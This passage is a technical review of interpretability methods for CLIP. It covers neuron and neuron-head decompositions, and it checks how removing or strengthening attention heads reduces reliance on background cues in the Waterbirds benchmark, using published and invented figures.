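The comparison with random neurons rules out the explanation that any cluttered picture fools CLIP. The comparison with similar words shows that the neuron descriptions contain associations that a search for words near the class names would miss. This experiment is better evidence for the descriptions than the reconstruction test, because it uses them to predict errors on new pictures.

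However, the success rate is high only for dog and deer. For the other pairs, CLIP classified at least 92 of the 100 pictures correctly, and the result for bird and frog (8.0, with a standard deviation of 4.5 over three runs) is hard to distinguish from the 5.0 for similar words. The experiment also doesn't show that the shared neurons cause the errors. Gandelsman and colleagues' heatmaps trace the errors to the added objects, but those objects could affect the result through other neurons too. One could test this by mean-ablating the chosen neurons' second-order effects and counting how many of the pictures CLIP then classifies correctly.

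The cues found this way also differ from the one in Waterbirds. Water tends to appear with waterbirds in photographs, but an object that pushes the classification of a dog towards "deer" may never appear with deer. The association may exist only because the network uses the same neuron for the object and for deer. More balanced photographs might not remove such an association, and someone who looks only for plausible cues would not think to test for it.

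### Segmentation and the limits of the method

A neuron's activations on the patches form a heatmap. To find the pixels that belong to an object, Gandelsman and colleagues took the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions had the largest absolute dot products with the class name's embedding. They averaged these neurons' activations on each patch and counted everything above a threshold as part of the object. The mIoU was less than one point higher than with the heatmaps of direct contributions, which is modest evidence in favor of the neuron directions.

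The second-order effect leaves out some of what a neuron does. Gandelsman and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed, but a neuron also affects which positions later heads attend to. A neuron that drew a head's attention towards water without writing anything about water itself would be very important for Waterbirds, yet its second-order effect could be small. The method also ignores how neurons affect one another, so it omits paths that run from a neuron through a later MLP to a head. In an image meant to push CLIP from "bird" to "frog", a neuron that writes towards a useful concept may stay inactive because another neuron is active.

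Computing time is a smaller limitation. The method needs no training, and all the experiments ran on a single GPU, but the layer-by-layer ablations for ViT-L took five days.

### Neuron-head pairs in CLIP's ResNets

Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, applied a similar idea to CLIP's convolutional image encoders. A ResNet also adds each block's output to a running total, but then sets any negative entries in the total to zero. The result can't be split into one term per block, so the decomposition used for vision transformers doesn't work.

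The end of the network is simpler. CLIP's ResNets finish with one attention layer, called attention pooling. It reads the activations of the last convolutional layer and produces the image vector. If z(i, n) is the activation of neuron n at position i (with a learned number for the position added), the image vector is

v(I) = Σ_n Σ_h [Σ_i α(i, h) · z(i, n)] · W_VO(n, h)

where W_VO(n, h) is the row of head h's matrix that belongs to neuron n. Each pair of a neuron and a head contributes one term. RN50x16, the model Bu and Gandelsman mainly studied, has 3,072 such neurons and 48 heads, which makes about 147,000 pairs. Nothing comes after the heads, so later components cannot compensate for a missing neuron here, although removing one could still change the attention weights.

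A neuron's total contribution is the sum of its terms over all 48 heads, and corresponds to the second-order effect in a vision transformer. A single direction is not enough to describe this total. When Bu and Gandelsman replaced each neuron's contribution with its first principal component, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. Two components per neuron gave 69.0%, and four gave 70.0%. With one direction for each neuron-head pair, accuracy stayed at 70.7%. The larger RN50x64 showed the same pattern, with 73.9% accuracy using one direction per pair and 71.0% using one per neuron.

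The perfect score for pairs follows from the formula, although Bu and Gandelsman present it as an experimental finding. A pair's term is a number times the fixed vector W_VO(n, h), so it always lies along that vector. The result for neurons is the informative one, because it shows that the heads send a neuron's output in different enough directions that a single list of words misses part of what the neuron does, as in the invented case with heads A and B.

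CLIP keeps most of its accuracy with a fairly small share of the pairs. Bu and Gandelsman ranked all pairs by the size of their largest contributions, kept the top 20% and mean-ablated the other 80% for every image. Accuracy fell by only about 5%. When they kept 10%, accuracy was nearly 38 percentage points higher with pairs than with whole neurons. Some of this advantage is to be expected, because keeping 10% of the neurons means keeping about 14,700 pairs in blocks of 48, useful or not, while ranking pairs individually makes it possible to keep the best ones from any neuron. The top 20% is still more than 29,000 pairs, too many for anyone to read through.

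Neuron-head pairs sometimes divide a neuron's concept into narrower ones. Neuron #624 has its largest effect on images of butterflies, but when it is read through head 21, the images with the largest effect mostly show clothing with butterflies on it. Bu and Gandelsman looked for more cases in six neurons, chosen at random from thirty whose directions closely matched some English word, and found several narrower concepts in each. ChatGPT first compared the images and suggested which pairs to inspect, so the search shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are.

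The text labels for the butterfly-clothing pair don't mention clothing. Orthogonal matching pursuit describes the pair with "butterfly", "grizzlies" and a negative weight for "roses", and the pair's direction is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". In another case, reading a neuron through a head does improve its label. Neuron #2384 has its largest effects on pictures of routers, but its top words are "kobe", "redmond" and a negative "alfa". When the neuron is read through head 35, the top word is "routers".

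Bu and Gandelsman used the pairs to divide photographs into labelled regions. On PASCAL Context, a benchmark with many classes per image, multiplying each neuron's activation map by the matching head's heatmap gave an mIoU of 26.2%, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method on the same network. The heatmaps alone reached 24.7% and the activation maps alone 16.5%, so most of the result comes from the heads. The best method for vision transformers scores 40.1%. Bu and Gandelsman also used the pairs to track how the cars in a photo collection changed from one model year to the next. The size of the contributions from the five pairs closest to "yellow" had a correlation of 0.85 with the true share of yellow cars, and for "convertible" the correlation was 0.71.

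Ablating neuron-head pairs could remove a background cue more precisely than ablating whole heads. For example, one could mean-ablate only the part of a head's output that comes from neurons that respond to water. But Bu and Gandelsman find that many pairs are still polysemantic. They measured how similar each component's top ten images are, and found closely matching images for far more pairs than neurons. However, there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so the count doesn't show that a typical pair is any less polysemantic than a typical neuron. Removing the pairs labelled "water" could still delete information about unrelated things, and it would miss any pair that responds to water but isn't labelled with it.

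## Removing the location heads on Waterbirds

Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether the labels are good enough to act on. They removed the heads with place-related TextSpan descriptions from the image vector, then classified the Waterbirds images again. In ViT-L, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. It rose much less in two other models, although the background gaps in all three fell by similar proportions.

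### Four birds with invented numbers

Suppose an image shows a landbird pasted onto a lake, and we measure the margin in favour of "landbird", so a positive margin means the classifier is right. The heads that respond to the bird contribute +0.04, the location heads contribute −0.06, and everything else contributes +0.01. The margin is therefore −0.01, and the classifier answers "waterbird". If the location heads' average contribution is 0, mean-ablating them raises the margin to +0.05, and the answer becomes "landbird".

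The table adds the other three groups, using equally invented numbers:

| Image | Bird heads | Location heads | Rest | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | +0.04 | −0.06 | +0.01 | −0.01 (wrong) | +0.05 |
| Landbird on land | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.11 | +0.05 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.04 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.03 (wrong) | −0.03 |
| Waterbird on water | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.01 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

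The edit corrects both birds on the unusual background, but it also moves both birds on the usual background closer to the boundary, and some images like these will cross it. For example, if a duck on a lake is partly hidden, so that the bird heads contribute only −0.005, its margin goes from −0.055 (right) to +0.005 (wrong). Removing a background cue should therefore raise accuracy in the two mismatched groups and may lower it in the two matched ones.

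The result also depends on the average. If it were +0.04 instead of 0, perhaps because most of the averaged photographs were taken on land, all four margins would be 0.04 higher and CLIP would misclassify both waterbirds. Gandelsman and colleagues averaged over ImageNet when they ablated whole layers, and they don't name a different dataset for Waterbirds. Averaging over Waterbirds itself would raise the same issue, because 74% of its training images have a land background, compared with half of its test images.

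### Choosing the heads and measuring the result

Gandelsman and colleagues annotated the role of each head by hand from its TextSpan descriptions. They then mean-ablated the direct contributions of all the heads they had marked "geolocation" (where in the world a picture was taken) or "image-location" (what kind of surroundings it shows). The procedure involved no training and used no labelled Waterbirds images. As a baseline, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

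| | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Best of five random draws | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads removed | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

The paper doesn't list the removed heads or say how many there were. For ViT-L, the published descriptions allow a guess. At least seven heads have places or settings in all five of their descriptions: L20H6, L21H1, L21H11, L22H2, L22H12, L22H13 and L23H3. At least eight more have them in three or four. L21H13's descriptions, for example, mention a farmhouse, a fishing port, Liechtenstein, the Everglades and a motorsport race. Someone choosing heads from these descriptions might therefore remove seven, or fifteen or more if they were less strict.

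The labels also don't match the cue exactly. The descriptions of L23H5 include "Flowing water bodies" and "A meadow", alongside tree branches, a plume of smoke and spring blossom. This head is arguably more relevant to the difference between water and land than a head that distinguishes countries, but someone looking for "location" heads might well label it "nature" and not remove it.

### Accuracy in each group

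Gandelsman and colleagues also published the accuracy for each group before and after the edit, shown in the table below. The last three rows are calculated from those figures. The background gap for a class is its accuracy on the usual background minus its accuracy on the unusual one.

| | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
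| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Background gap, landbirds | 50.5 → 36.8 | 47.1 → 22.0 | 25.4 → 10.1 |
| Background gap, waterbirds | 22.6 → −1.1 | 26.9 → 14.3 | 32.6 → 19.0 |
| Mean of the two gaps | 36.6 → 17.9 | 37.0 → 18.2 | 29.0 → 14.6 |

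The changes mostly follow the expected pattern. In all three models, accuracy rose in both mismatched groups and fell on waterbirds on water. Accuracy on landbirds on land changed by less than two points either way. After the edit, ViT-L correctly classified roughly 570 more landbirds on water and 75 more waterbirds on land, but about six fewer waterbirds on water.

Removing the location heads reduced the mean background gap by about half in all three models, but worst-group accuracy rose by very different amounts (11.9, 25.2 and 6.1 points).

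A gap can also shrink because accuracy falls in the better group, so it shouldn't be read alone. In ViT-L, almost all of the 12.6-point reduction for waterbirds came from higher accuracy on land backgrounds. In ViT-H, 7.5 points of the 13.6-point reduction came from lower accuracy on water backgrounds.

Even in ViT-L, accuracy on landbirds is still 22 points lower over water than over land. Other heads also carry information about the scene, and the edit does not remove the location heads' indirect effects.

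The gaps for ViT-B are harder to explain. After the edit, it classifies waterbirds equally accurately on both backgrounds, but its accuracy on landbirds is still 36.8 points lower on water than on land. If a water background only pushed every image towards "waterbird", ViT-B should also classify waterbirds more accurately on water. Perhaps that push exists, but ViT-B also has more trouble recognising waterbirds against water, and the two effects cancel out. Pasting the same birds onto both kinds of background and comparing their margins would test this.

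### ViT-H's bias against waterbirds

After the edit, ViT-H still recognises only 43.3% of waterbirds on land. The background can't be the whole reason, since the model recognises only 62.3% of them on water. Averaged over the two backgrounds, its accuracy is 93% for landbirds and 52.8% for waterbirds. ViT-H is biased towards "landbird" on either background, and removing the location heads didn't change that, since its average accuracy on waterbirds was 53.5% before the edit.

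Worst-group accuracy combines this kind of class bias with reliance on the background. To separate them, imagine leaving all the heads in place and adding the same constant to every margin. This makes one answer more likely for all images. It therefore raises accuracy on one mismatched group and lowers it on the other, and worst-group accuracy is highest where the two meet. If they change at about the same rate, they meet at their average:

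| Model | Worst group after removing location heads | Mean of the two mismatched groups, before | Mean of the two mismatched groups, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 57.5 | 54.6 | 69.6 |
| ViT-L-14 | 72.9 | 57.0 | 75.4 |
| ViT-H-14 | 43.3 | 54.1 | 65.6 |

By this rough estimate, moving the boundary alone could have raised ViT-H's worst-group accuracy to about 54%, well above the 43.3% that Gandelsman and colleagues got by removing heads. For ViT-B, moving the boundary would have done nearly as well as removing heads. ViT-L is the only model where removing heads raised worst-group accuracy far beyond what moving the boundary could achieve.

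But shifting the decision boundary cannot raise accuracy on both mismatched groups at once, and removing the location heads did so in every model. The mean accuracy of these two groups rose by 11 to 19 points, which is better evidence that the edit reduced reliance on the background than the rise in worst-group accuracy. The two changes can also be combined. In ViT-H, moving the boundary towards "waterbird" after removing the heads would improve accuracy on waterbirds but lower the 87.9% accuracy on landbirds over water. Choosing the size of the shift would require some labelled images, which the original procedure doesn't need.

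### Two inconsistencies in the published figures

Gandelsman and colleagues call the edit mean-ablation in their text but zeroing in the caption of the table with the overall accuracies. The choice only shifts the boundary between the classes. That could affect the worst group's accuracy, especially in a model as biased towards one class as ViT-H, but it can't explain why both mismatched groups improved. *Debiasing CLIP*, which removes a different, automatically chosen set of heads, reports no difference between mean-ablation and zeroing. That is reassuring, though the choice could matter more for a larger set of heads, whose average output could be larger.

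The second inconsistency concerns the overall accuracies themselves. The Waterbirds test set has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, so the overall accuracy should be

(2,255 × (a₁ + a₂) + 642 × (a₃ + a₄)) / 5,794

where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies for landbirds on land and water, and a₃ and a₄ are those for waterbirds. The results are:

| Model | Published | Calculated from the groups |
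|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 76.7 → 83.8 | 71.7 → 77.0 |
| ViT-L-14 | 73.1 → 84.2 | 73.1 → 84.1 |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.0 → 84.1 | 77.0 → 84.1 |

The figures for ViT-L and ViT-H agree apart from rounding, but those for ViT-B do not. As long as each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, the overall accuracy must lie between the accuracies for the two classes, whatever the mix of landbirds and waterbirds. For the unmodified ViT-B, the class accuracies are 70.9% and 74.8%, so the published overall accuracy of 76.7% is too high. After the edit, they are 75.9% and 81.1%, so the published 83.8% is also too high.

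The error is probably in the overall accuracies, not the group table. The group table shows accuracy on landbirds on water rising from 45.6% to 57.5%, and the main results table gives the same two figures. *Debiasing CLIP* also repeated the experiment on this architecture and measured overall accuracies of 72.1% and 76.7%, close to the 71.7% and 77.0% calculated from the groups. If the overall accuracies were right and only the figures for landbirds on water were wrong, that group would have to go from 58.4% to 74.9%, and ViT-B would have the best worst-group result of the three models.

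### What the random baseline implies

The random baseline is the best of five draws rather than their average, which makes it harder to beat. If the location heads were no better than a random set of the same size, they would have a 1 in 6 chance of beating all five draws in a given model, and a 1 in 216 chance of doing so in all three, assuming the models are independent. So the choice of heads probably matters.

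Removing random heads also worked surprisingly well in ViT-L and ViT-B. The best random draw gained 10.0 points in ViT-L, compared with 25.2 for the location heads, and 6.7 points in ViT-B, compared with 11.9. In ViT-H, none of the five random draws raised worst-group accuracy.

One possible explanation for the random baseline's improvement is that some of the randomly removed heads were location heads, so it improved for the same reason as the main result. If ten of the 64 late heads in ViT-L carry the background cue and each draw takes ten of the 64, a draw includes 1.6 such heads on average. There is then a 63% chance that at least one of the five draws includes three or more.

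The other explanation is that removing the heads shifted the boundary. Mean-ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a dataset, which may differ from its average over Waterbirds. If it does, removing the head moves the margins in one direction on average. ViT-L's best random result, 57.7%, is close to the 57.0% estimated above for a shift alone. That could be a coincidence. The random gain was mostly a shift if accuracy fell on the other mismatched group while it rose on the worst one, but Gandelsman and colleagues give only the worst-group accuracy for the random draws.

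Whether the comparison is fair also depends on details the paper leaves out. If the random heads were drawn from all 384 in ViT-L, each draw of ten would have included fewer than two from the last four layers on average, and earlier heads have little direct effect. Removing ten location heads from the last four layers would then be a much larger intervention than removing ten random ones. The number of heads removed may also differ, since there could be seven or fifteen location heads. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers would be a more informative baseline.

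### Repeating the experiment

*Debiasing CLIP* proposes a way of finding heads automatically, and reruns the hand-picked ablation for comparison under the name "TextSpan". In the table, the original overall accuracies are the ones calculated from the groups:

| Model | Worst group, original | Worst group, rerun | Overall, original | Overall, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 49.7 → 62.3 | 71.7 → 77.0 | 72.1 → 76.7 |
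| ViT-L-14 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 44.5 → 61.8 | 73.1 → 84.1 | 72.3 → 78.5 |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 50.3 → 58.7 | 77.0 → 84.1 | 69.5 → 71.5 |

Worst-group accuracy rose again in all three models, by 12.6 points in ViT-B, 17.3 in ViT-L and 8.4 in ViT-H. ViT-L still gained the most, but its lead was much smaller. After the edit, its worst-group accuracy was 11.1 points below the original result.

The choice of heads can't explain why the unmodified models also scored differently. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation too, since both test sets had 5,794 images and zero-shot classification involves no random training. The wording of the prompts may be responsible. *Debiasing CLIP* used "A photo of a" followed by the class name, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues' example template starts with "An image of a". Different sentences have different vectors, which changes every margin. The trained weights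 may also differ. Gandelsman and colleagues used OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-text pairs, while *Debiasing CLIP* specifies only OpenCLIP and the model sizes.

For ViT-H, the differences between the rerun and the original look like a shift in the boundary between "landbird" and "waterbird". In the rerun, the unmodified model's worst-group accuracy was 13.1 points higher and its overall accuracy was 7.5 points lower. The original model strongly favoured "landbird". A prompt that favoured "waterbird" more would change both accuracies in these directions, because it would raise accuracy on waterbirds on land, which was the worst group, and lower it on landbirds, which make up 78% of the test set. Confirming this would require accuracies for each group.

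ViT-L had similar starting points in the two studies, so its smaller gain is probably due more to which heads were removed. *Debiasing CLIP* notes that people may disagree about a head's role. Its example is a head with descriptions such as "Submerged underwater scene" and "Peaceful rural farmland", which someone might mark as a background head for Waterbirds. Neither study lists the heads it removed, so the overlap between the two sets is unknown. If several people annotated the same 64 lists, measuring accuracy after removing the heads each person chose would show how much the result depends on the annotator.

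*Debiasing CLIP* also tested removing the hand-picked heads on CounterAnimal, which contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. The model chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On the animals in uncommon surroundings, where removing the background cue should help, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 52.6% in ViT-B, from 66.1% to 62.5% in ViT-L and from 72.7% to 71.4% in ViT-H.

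The study also reports that the gap in accuracy between common and uncommon surroundings widened by the same amounts, but this adds no information. For each model, the published gap and the accuracy in uncommon surroundings add up to the same total with or without the ablation (81.9% for ViT-L, for example), so the edited model's gap evidently uses the unedited model's accuracy in common surroundings. The edited model's accuracy there may have fallen just as much. If it did, the heads mattered for recognising animals in general, and the edit did not increase reliance on the background.

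One reason for such losses may be that location heads also carry useful information. *Debiasing CLIP* distinguishes heads that represent the background from heads that associate the background with a kind of bird, and says it is unclear which kind the hand-picked heads are. Removing the first kind removes information about where the bird is. This does no harm when the task is only to identify the bird, but it would make it harder to recognise "a photo of a landbird on ocean", the kind of prompt that *Debiasing CLIP* used to test recognition of the bird and background together.

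### Knowing the cue beforehand

Gandelsman and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce known spurious cues. TextSpan can describe a head as being about places, but the description doesn't show that place is irrelevant to the difference between a gull and a sparrow. On Waterbirds, the spurious cue was already known because Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset around the background. With an unfamiliar collection of photographs, someone would first have to suspect a cue, and would also need images in which the cue appears without its usual class to check whether removing heads had helped.

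A user also needs to know whether the background will be misleading in the images they want to classify. It is a useful clue if most waterbirds are on water. We can estimate overall accuracy in that case by weighting the four group accuracies by their proportions in the Waterbirds training split, where 95% of each class has the usual background. Removing the location heads would then raise accuracy from 92.3% to 93.2% in ViT-L and from 88.9% to 89.1% in ViT-H, but lower it from 91.6% to 89.7% in ViT-B. Someone sorting ordinary bird photographs with ViT-B would do better to keep the location heads, unless errors on birds in unusual places were especially serious.

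## Choosing what to remove without reading labels

*Debiasing CLIP* proposes Locate-Then-Correct, a method that doesn't rely on anyone's reading of the descriptions. It chooses heads by counting how often each one contributes most to CLIP's errors. The method also strengthens a second set of heads, and this step accounts for most of its improvement on Waterbirds.

### Counting the heads behind the errors

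Locate-Then-Correct starts from each head's part of the margin. For a class y and the other class ȳ, head h in layer l has the score

V(l, h) = ⟨c_head(l, h), û(y) − û(ȳ)⟩

The method then works as follows:

1. Take only the mismatched images (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land), and separate the ones CLIP classifies wrongly from the ones it classifies correctly.
2. For each image, find the head with the highest score and ignore all the others.
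3. For each head, compute the share of the wrongly classified images on which it came top, and the same share for the correctly classified images.
4. Subtract the second share from the first. A clearly positive difference marks the head as spurious, and a clearly negative one marks it as class-relevant. The difference must exceed a threshold of 1 divided by the number of heads that came top at least once.

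*Debiasing CLIP* sets y to the true class, which is confusing for wrongly classified images. If a landbird is on water, a background head pushes CLIP towards "waterbird", so the head's score for the true class is negative and should almost never be the highest. The paper's derivation avoids this by dividing the scores by their total, which is negative when CLIP is wrong, so the division reverses their signs. In effect, the method scores a wrongly classified image for the class that CLIP chose.

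The invented counts below follow that reading, with three heads, 100 wrongly classified images and 200 correctly classified ones:

| Head | Top on wrong images | Top on correct images | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 (60%) | 20 (10%) | +50 points |
| B | 15 (15%) | 120 (60%) | −45 points |
| C | 25 (25%) | 60 (30%) | −5 points |

The threshold is 1/3, or about 33 points. Head A is therefore spurious, head B is class-relevant, and the method leaves head C alone.

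Restricting the method to mismatched images matters because, in the other images, the bird and the background point to the same class, so a background head can rank first when the model's answer is right. When the researchers used all the images, the full method gave ViT-B-16 a worst-group accuracy of 15%, compared with 73.3% using only mismatched images, because it had classified spurious heads as class-relevant and strengthened them. ViT-H's accuracy fell by only two points, and in ViT-L the method chose the same heads either way.

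Because the method keeps only the top head for each image, it can miss information spread across many heads. If ten heads each carry a little information about the background, none of them may ever come top, even if their combined contribution is large.

The method doesn't always choose the heads that a person would pick by reading the labels. In ViT-B, the main spurious head is L10H10, whose TextSpan descriptions include "Tranquil boating on a lake" and "Serene garden pond". But in ViT-L, the method removes only L23H14, which someone looking for location heads would probably keep, because its descriptions include "An image with dogs", "Majestic soaring birds" and "Picture with boats".

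### Strengthening the class-relevant heads

Locate-Then-Correct mean-ablates the spurious heads and then edits the class-relevant ones. GPT-4o lists visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, each as a pair of short descriptions. The method subtracts one description's vector from the other's and scales the result to length one. This gives a direction u, and each class-relevant head's contribution c becomes

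c + ⟨c, u⟩ · u

The edit doubles the part of c that lies along u and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if c is (0.02, 0.05) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0.04, 0.05). The method does this for each pair of descriptions in turn, so two pairs with nearly the same direction would roughly quadruple the part of c along that direction.

A language model's list of differences may include the habitat, as in the example pair that *Debiasing CLIP* gives, "water background" and "land background". Strengthening the direction for this difference in the whole image vector would make CLIP rely more on the background cue. Strengthening it only in heads that respond mainly to the bird should do less harm, because those heads contribute little along that direction.

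The results fit this explanation. Strengthening the directions only in class-relevant heads raised worst-group accuracy to 67.3% in ViT-B, 72.9% in ViT-L and 69.7% in ViT-H. Strengthening them in the whole image vector, with the same descriptions, gave 45.6%, 45.2% and 42.8%, below the unmodified model in two of the three cases.

### Results on Waterbirds

*Debiasing CLIP* compares the method with the hand-picked ablation and with two earlier methods that edit whole vectors. RoboShot asks a language model for harmful and helpful features, removes the harmful directions from the image vector and strengthens the helpful ones. Ortho-Cali edits the sentence vectors so that prompts naming the same class with different backgrounds become more alike. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with overall accuracy in brackets:

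| | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.7 (72.1) | 44.5 (72.3) | 50.3 (69.5) |
| Hand-picked heads removed | 62.3 (76.7) | 61.8 (78.5) | 58.7 (71.5) |
| RoboShot | 57.5 (63.0) | 70.5 (79.0) | 60.7 (71.6) |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1 (73.3) | 73.3 (78.6) | 18.1 (41.9) |
| Locate-Then-Correct, true groups | 73.3 (74.6) | 74.6 (84.1) | 71.3 (74.9) |
| Locate-Then-Correct, predicted groups | 61.8 (72.0) | 75.5 (84.0) | 73.7 (77.4) |

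With true group labels, Locate-Then-Correct beats the best other method by 5.2 points in ViT-B, 1.3 in ViT-L and 10.6 in ViT-H. The lead in ViT-L is too small to mean much. The paper's abstract claims a gain of more than 50% over methods that need no training. That matches the 53-point lead over Ortho-Cali in ViT-H, where Ortho-Cali failed badly, but a lead that large isn't typical.

The last row uses CLIP's own zero-shot guesses in place of the true group labels. The guesses appear to replace only the background labels, so the method would still need each bird's class label to identify the images CLIP got wrong. The guesses worked as well as true labels in the two larger models, but in ViT-B they made the method no better than picking heads by hand.

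The results also depend on which visual differences GPT-4o lists. Over three sets of descriptions, mean worst-group accuracy was 73.6% in ViT-B (standard deviation 0.5 points), 74.4% in ViT-L (2.9 points) and 66.7% in ViT-H (5.5 points). The 71.3% in the table for ViT-H is above that model's mean, and the differences between true and predicted groups in the larger models are within this variation.

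### How much of the gain comes from removal

*Debiasing CLIP* also tested removal and strengthening separately. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy from the unmodified model, in percentage points:

| | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hand-picked heads | +12.6 | +17.3 | +8.4 |
| Removing spurious heads only | +12.8 | +7.3 | +10.2 |
| Strengthening class-relevant heads only | +17.6 | +28.4 | +19.4 |
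| Removing and strengthening | +23.6 | +30.1 | +21.0 |
| Removing and strengthening, random heads | −12.8 | −29.3 | −7.2 |

If removing heads is the only change, choosing them automatically by counting works no better than choosing them by hand from their labels. The two methods score about the same in ViT-B and ViT-H, and choosing by hand scores ten points higher in ViT-L, where the automatic method removes only one head. The automatic method's advantage in the overall results therefore comes from the class directions. With those directions in use, removing the spurious heads adds 6.0 points in ViT-B but less than two in the larger models.

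The control with random heads shows that the full method depends on choosing the right heads. But it applies both edits to random heads, so the damage may come mostly from strengthening the wrong ones. It doesn't show whether removing the counted heads is better than removing the same number of random heads.

### The labelled images it needs

Locate-Then-Correct requires images with known classes and backgrounds, whereas choosing heads by their descriptions does not. *Debiasing CLIP* calls these images its validation set and reports 4,795 of them, 240 mismatched. These are the counts for the Waterbirds training split, not the much smaller official validation split. The test set is the usual one, so the method was not evaluated on the images used to choose the heads.

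*Debiasing CLIP* reports that the method can find the best heads with as few as 20% of the labelled images, which would be about 48 mismatched images.

Someone with thousands of labelled images could also train a small classifier on CLIP's image vectors. Ordinary training learns the 95-to-5 split, and its worst-group accuracy in ViT-L is only 62.5%. Just Train Twice (JTT), which repeats the difficult images many times during training, reached 81.6%. Head edits can still help after training. Applying Locate-Then-Correct to the trained JTT classifier raised its worst-group accuracy to 89.6%, and the same combination reached 86.4% in ViT-B and 89.1% in ViT-H.

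### Removing part of a head

Removing a whole head also deletes any useful information it carries. Gentile and colleagues avoid some of this loss by editing single paths within a head, which are the pairs of reading and writing directions that their method SITH labels. Singular value decomposition splits the head's matrix into these paths. For an input z, the head writes

Σ_j σ_j · ⟨z, a_j⟩ · b_j

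Here a_j and b_j are the reading and writing directions of path j, and the singular value σ_j is its strength. Suppose a head has a path for water with strength 3 and a path for feathers with strength 2. If the input scores 0.2 for water and 0.4 for feathers, the head writes 0.6 along its water direction and 0.8 along its feather direction. Setting the water path's strength to zero removes the 0.6 written along the water direction and leaves the 0.8 along the feather direction unchanged.

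The last four layers of ViT-L have 64 heads with 64 paths each, or 4,096 paths in total. Gentile and colleagues described each path with five concepts and used GPT-5-mini to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly those concepts related to background or location. They set the strength of every path that scored 3 or more to zero. They report that such edits reduce the model's sensitivity to spurious correlations.

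A language model still reads the labels here, so the result depends on whether they are right and where the cut-off is set. The procedure needs no labelled images, but it does use image data, because computing the labels means subtracting an average image vector taken from a large collection of captioned photographs.

This edit changes the head's output at every position, so it affects the computation in later layers, unlike mean-ablation of a direct contribution. It can remove some of the cue's indirect effects, but later components may also offset the edit. Like zeroing a whole head, it can shift the boundary between the classes.

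Basile and colleagues keep every part of a head and learn how much weight to give it. Their method, ResiDual, takes the principal components p_j of each component's output on ImageNet and replaces the output c with

Σ_j λ_j · ⟨c − μ, p_j⟩ · p_j

where μ is the average output and the λ_j are learned weights. Setting all of a head's weights to zero removes all of its variation, just as mean-ablation does. A weight above 1 strengthens a component. ResiDual can therefore remove some parts of a head and strengthen others, but it learns the weights from labelled images of the task.

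In OpenCLIP's ViT-L, ResiDual raised average accuracy over ten datasets from 70% to 92%, using about 43,000 learned weights. Learning one weight per head gave 84%, as did learning weights for the principal components of the final image vector. Working inside the heads therefore helped, although ResiDual also used many more weights.

Waterbirds was not one of the ten datasets, and ResiDual could easily make the model rely more on the background there. Most training images show the bird against its usual background, so training for average accuracy would reward strengthening the background components. Avoiding this would require balancing the four groups or giving the mismatched images more weight.

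Basile and colleagues also tested ways of choosing which 5% of the heads (about 19 of 384) to keep, with everything else set to zero. One rule, which requires no labels, keeps the heads whose output correlates best with the full image vector. It gave an average accuracy of 71%, compared with 33% for random heads. The rule would not suit Waterbirds either, because if the background strongly affects the image vector, the heads that carry it will correlate well with that vector.

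### Removing a direction from the final vector

One can also remove a background direction from the finished image vector instead of editing heads. If v is the image vector and d is a unit vector in the background direction, the edited vector is v − ⟨v, d⟩ · d. Because the image vector is a sum, this is the same as removing d from every component's contribution. Head ablation removes everything that varies in a few heads, while this edit removes only one direction but does so in every head, including those that carry the cue without being labelled for it.

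The drawback is that the edit cannot treat heads differently. Let t be the difference between the two sentence vectors. The new margin is

⟨v − ⟨v, d⟩ · d, t⟩ = ⟨v, t − ⟨t, d⟩ · d⟩

so editing all the images has the same effect as editing t once. If d is close to t, little remains for telling the classes apart. In the earlier invented case with two heads, the sentence vectors differed only in their first entry, and the sea also contributed only to that entry. Removing that direction would set every margin to zero, whereas removing head B corrected the answer. This is a real risk for Waterbirds, because the class names themselves mention habitats.

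Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, removed background directions from the image vectors of OpenCLIP's ViT-B-32. They used singular value decomposition to find 50 directions that capture most of the structure in the vectors, then rotated these directions so that each image had large coefficients on a few of them and small ones on the rest. To find the background directions, they wrote sentences combining kinds of bird with kinds of background, and looked for directions whose best-matching sentences shared a background but named different birds. They then set the coefficients on those directions to zero and rebuilt the vectors.

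Worst-group accuracy rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the vectors from all 50 directions gave 39.0%, so almost all of the gain came from removing the background directions. The method uses no class or group labels, but someone has to know that the background is the cue and list suitable birds and backgrounds.

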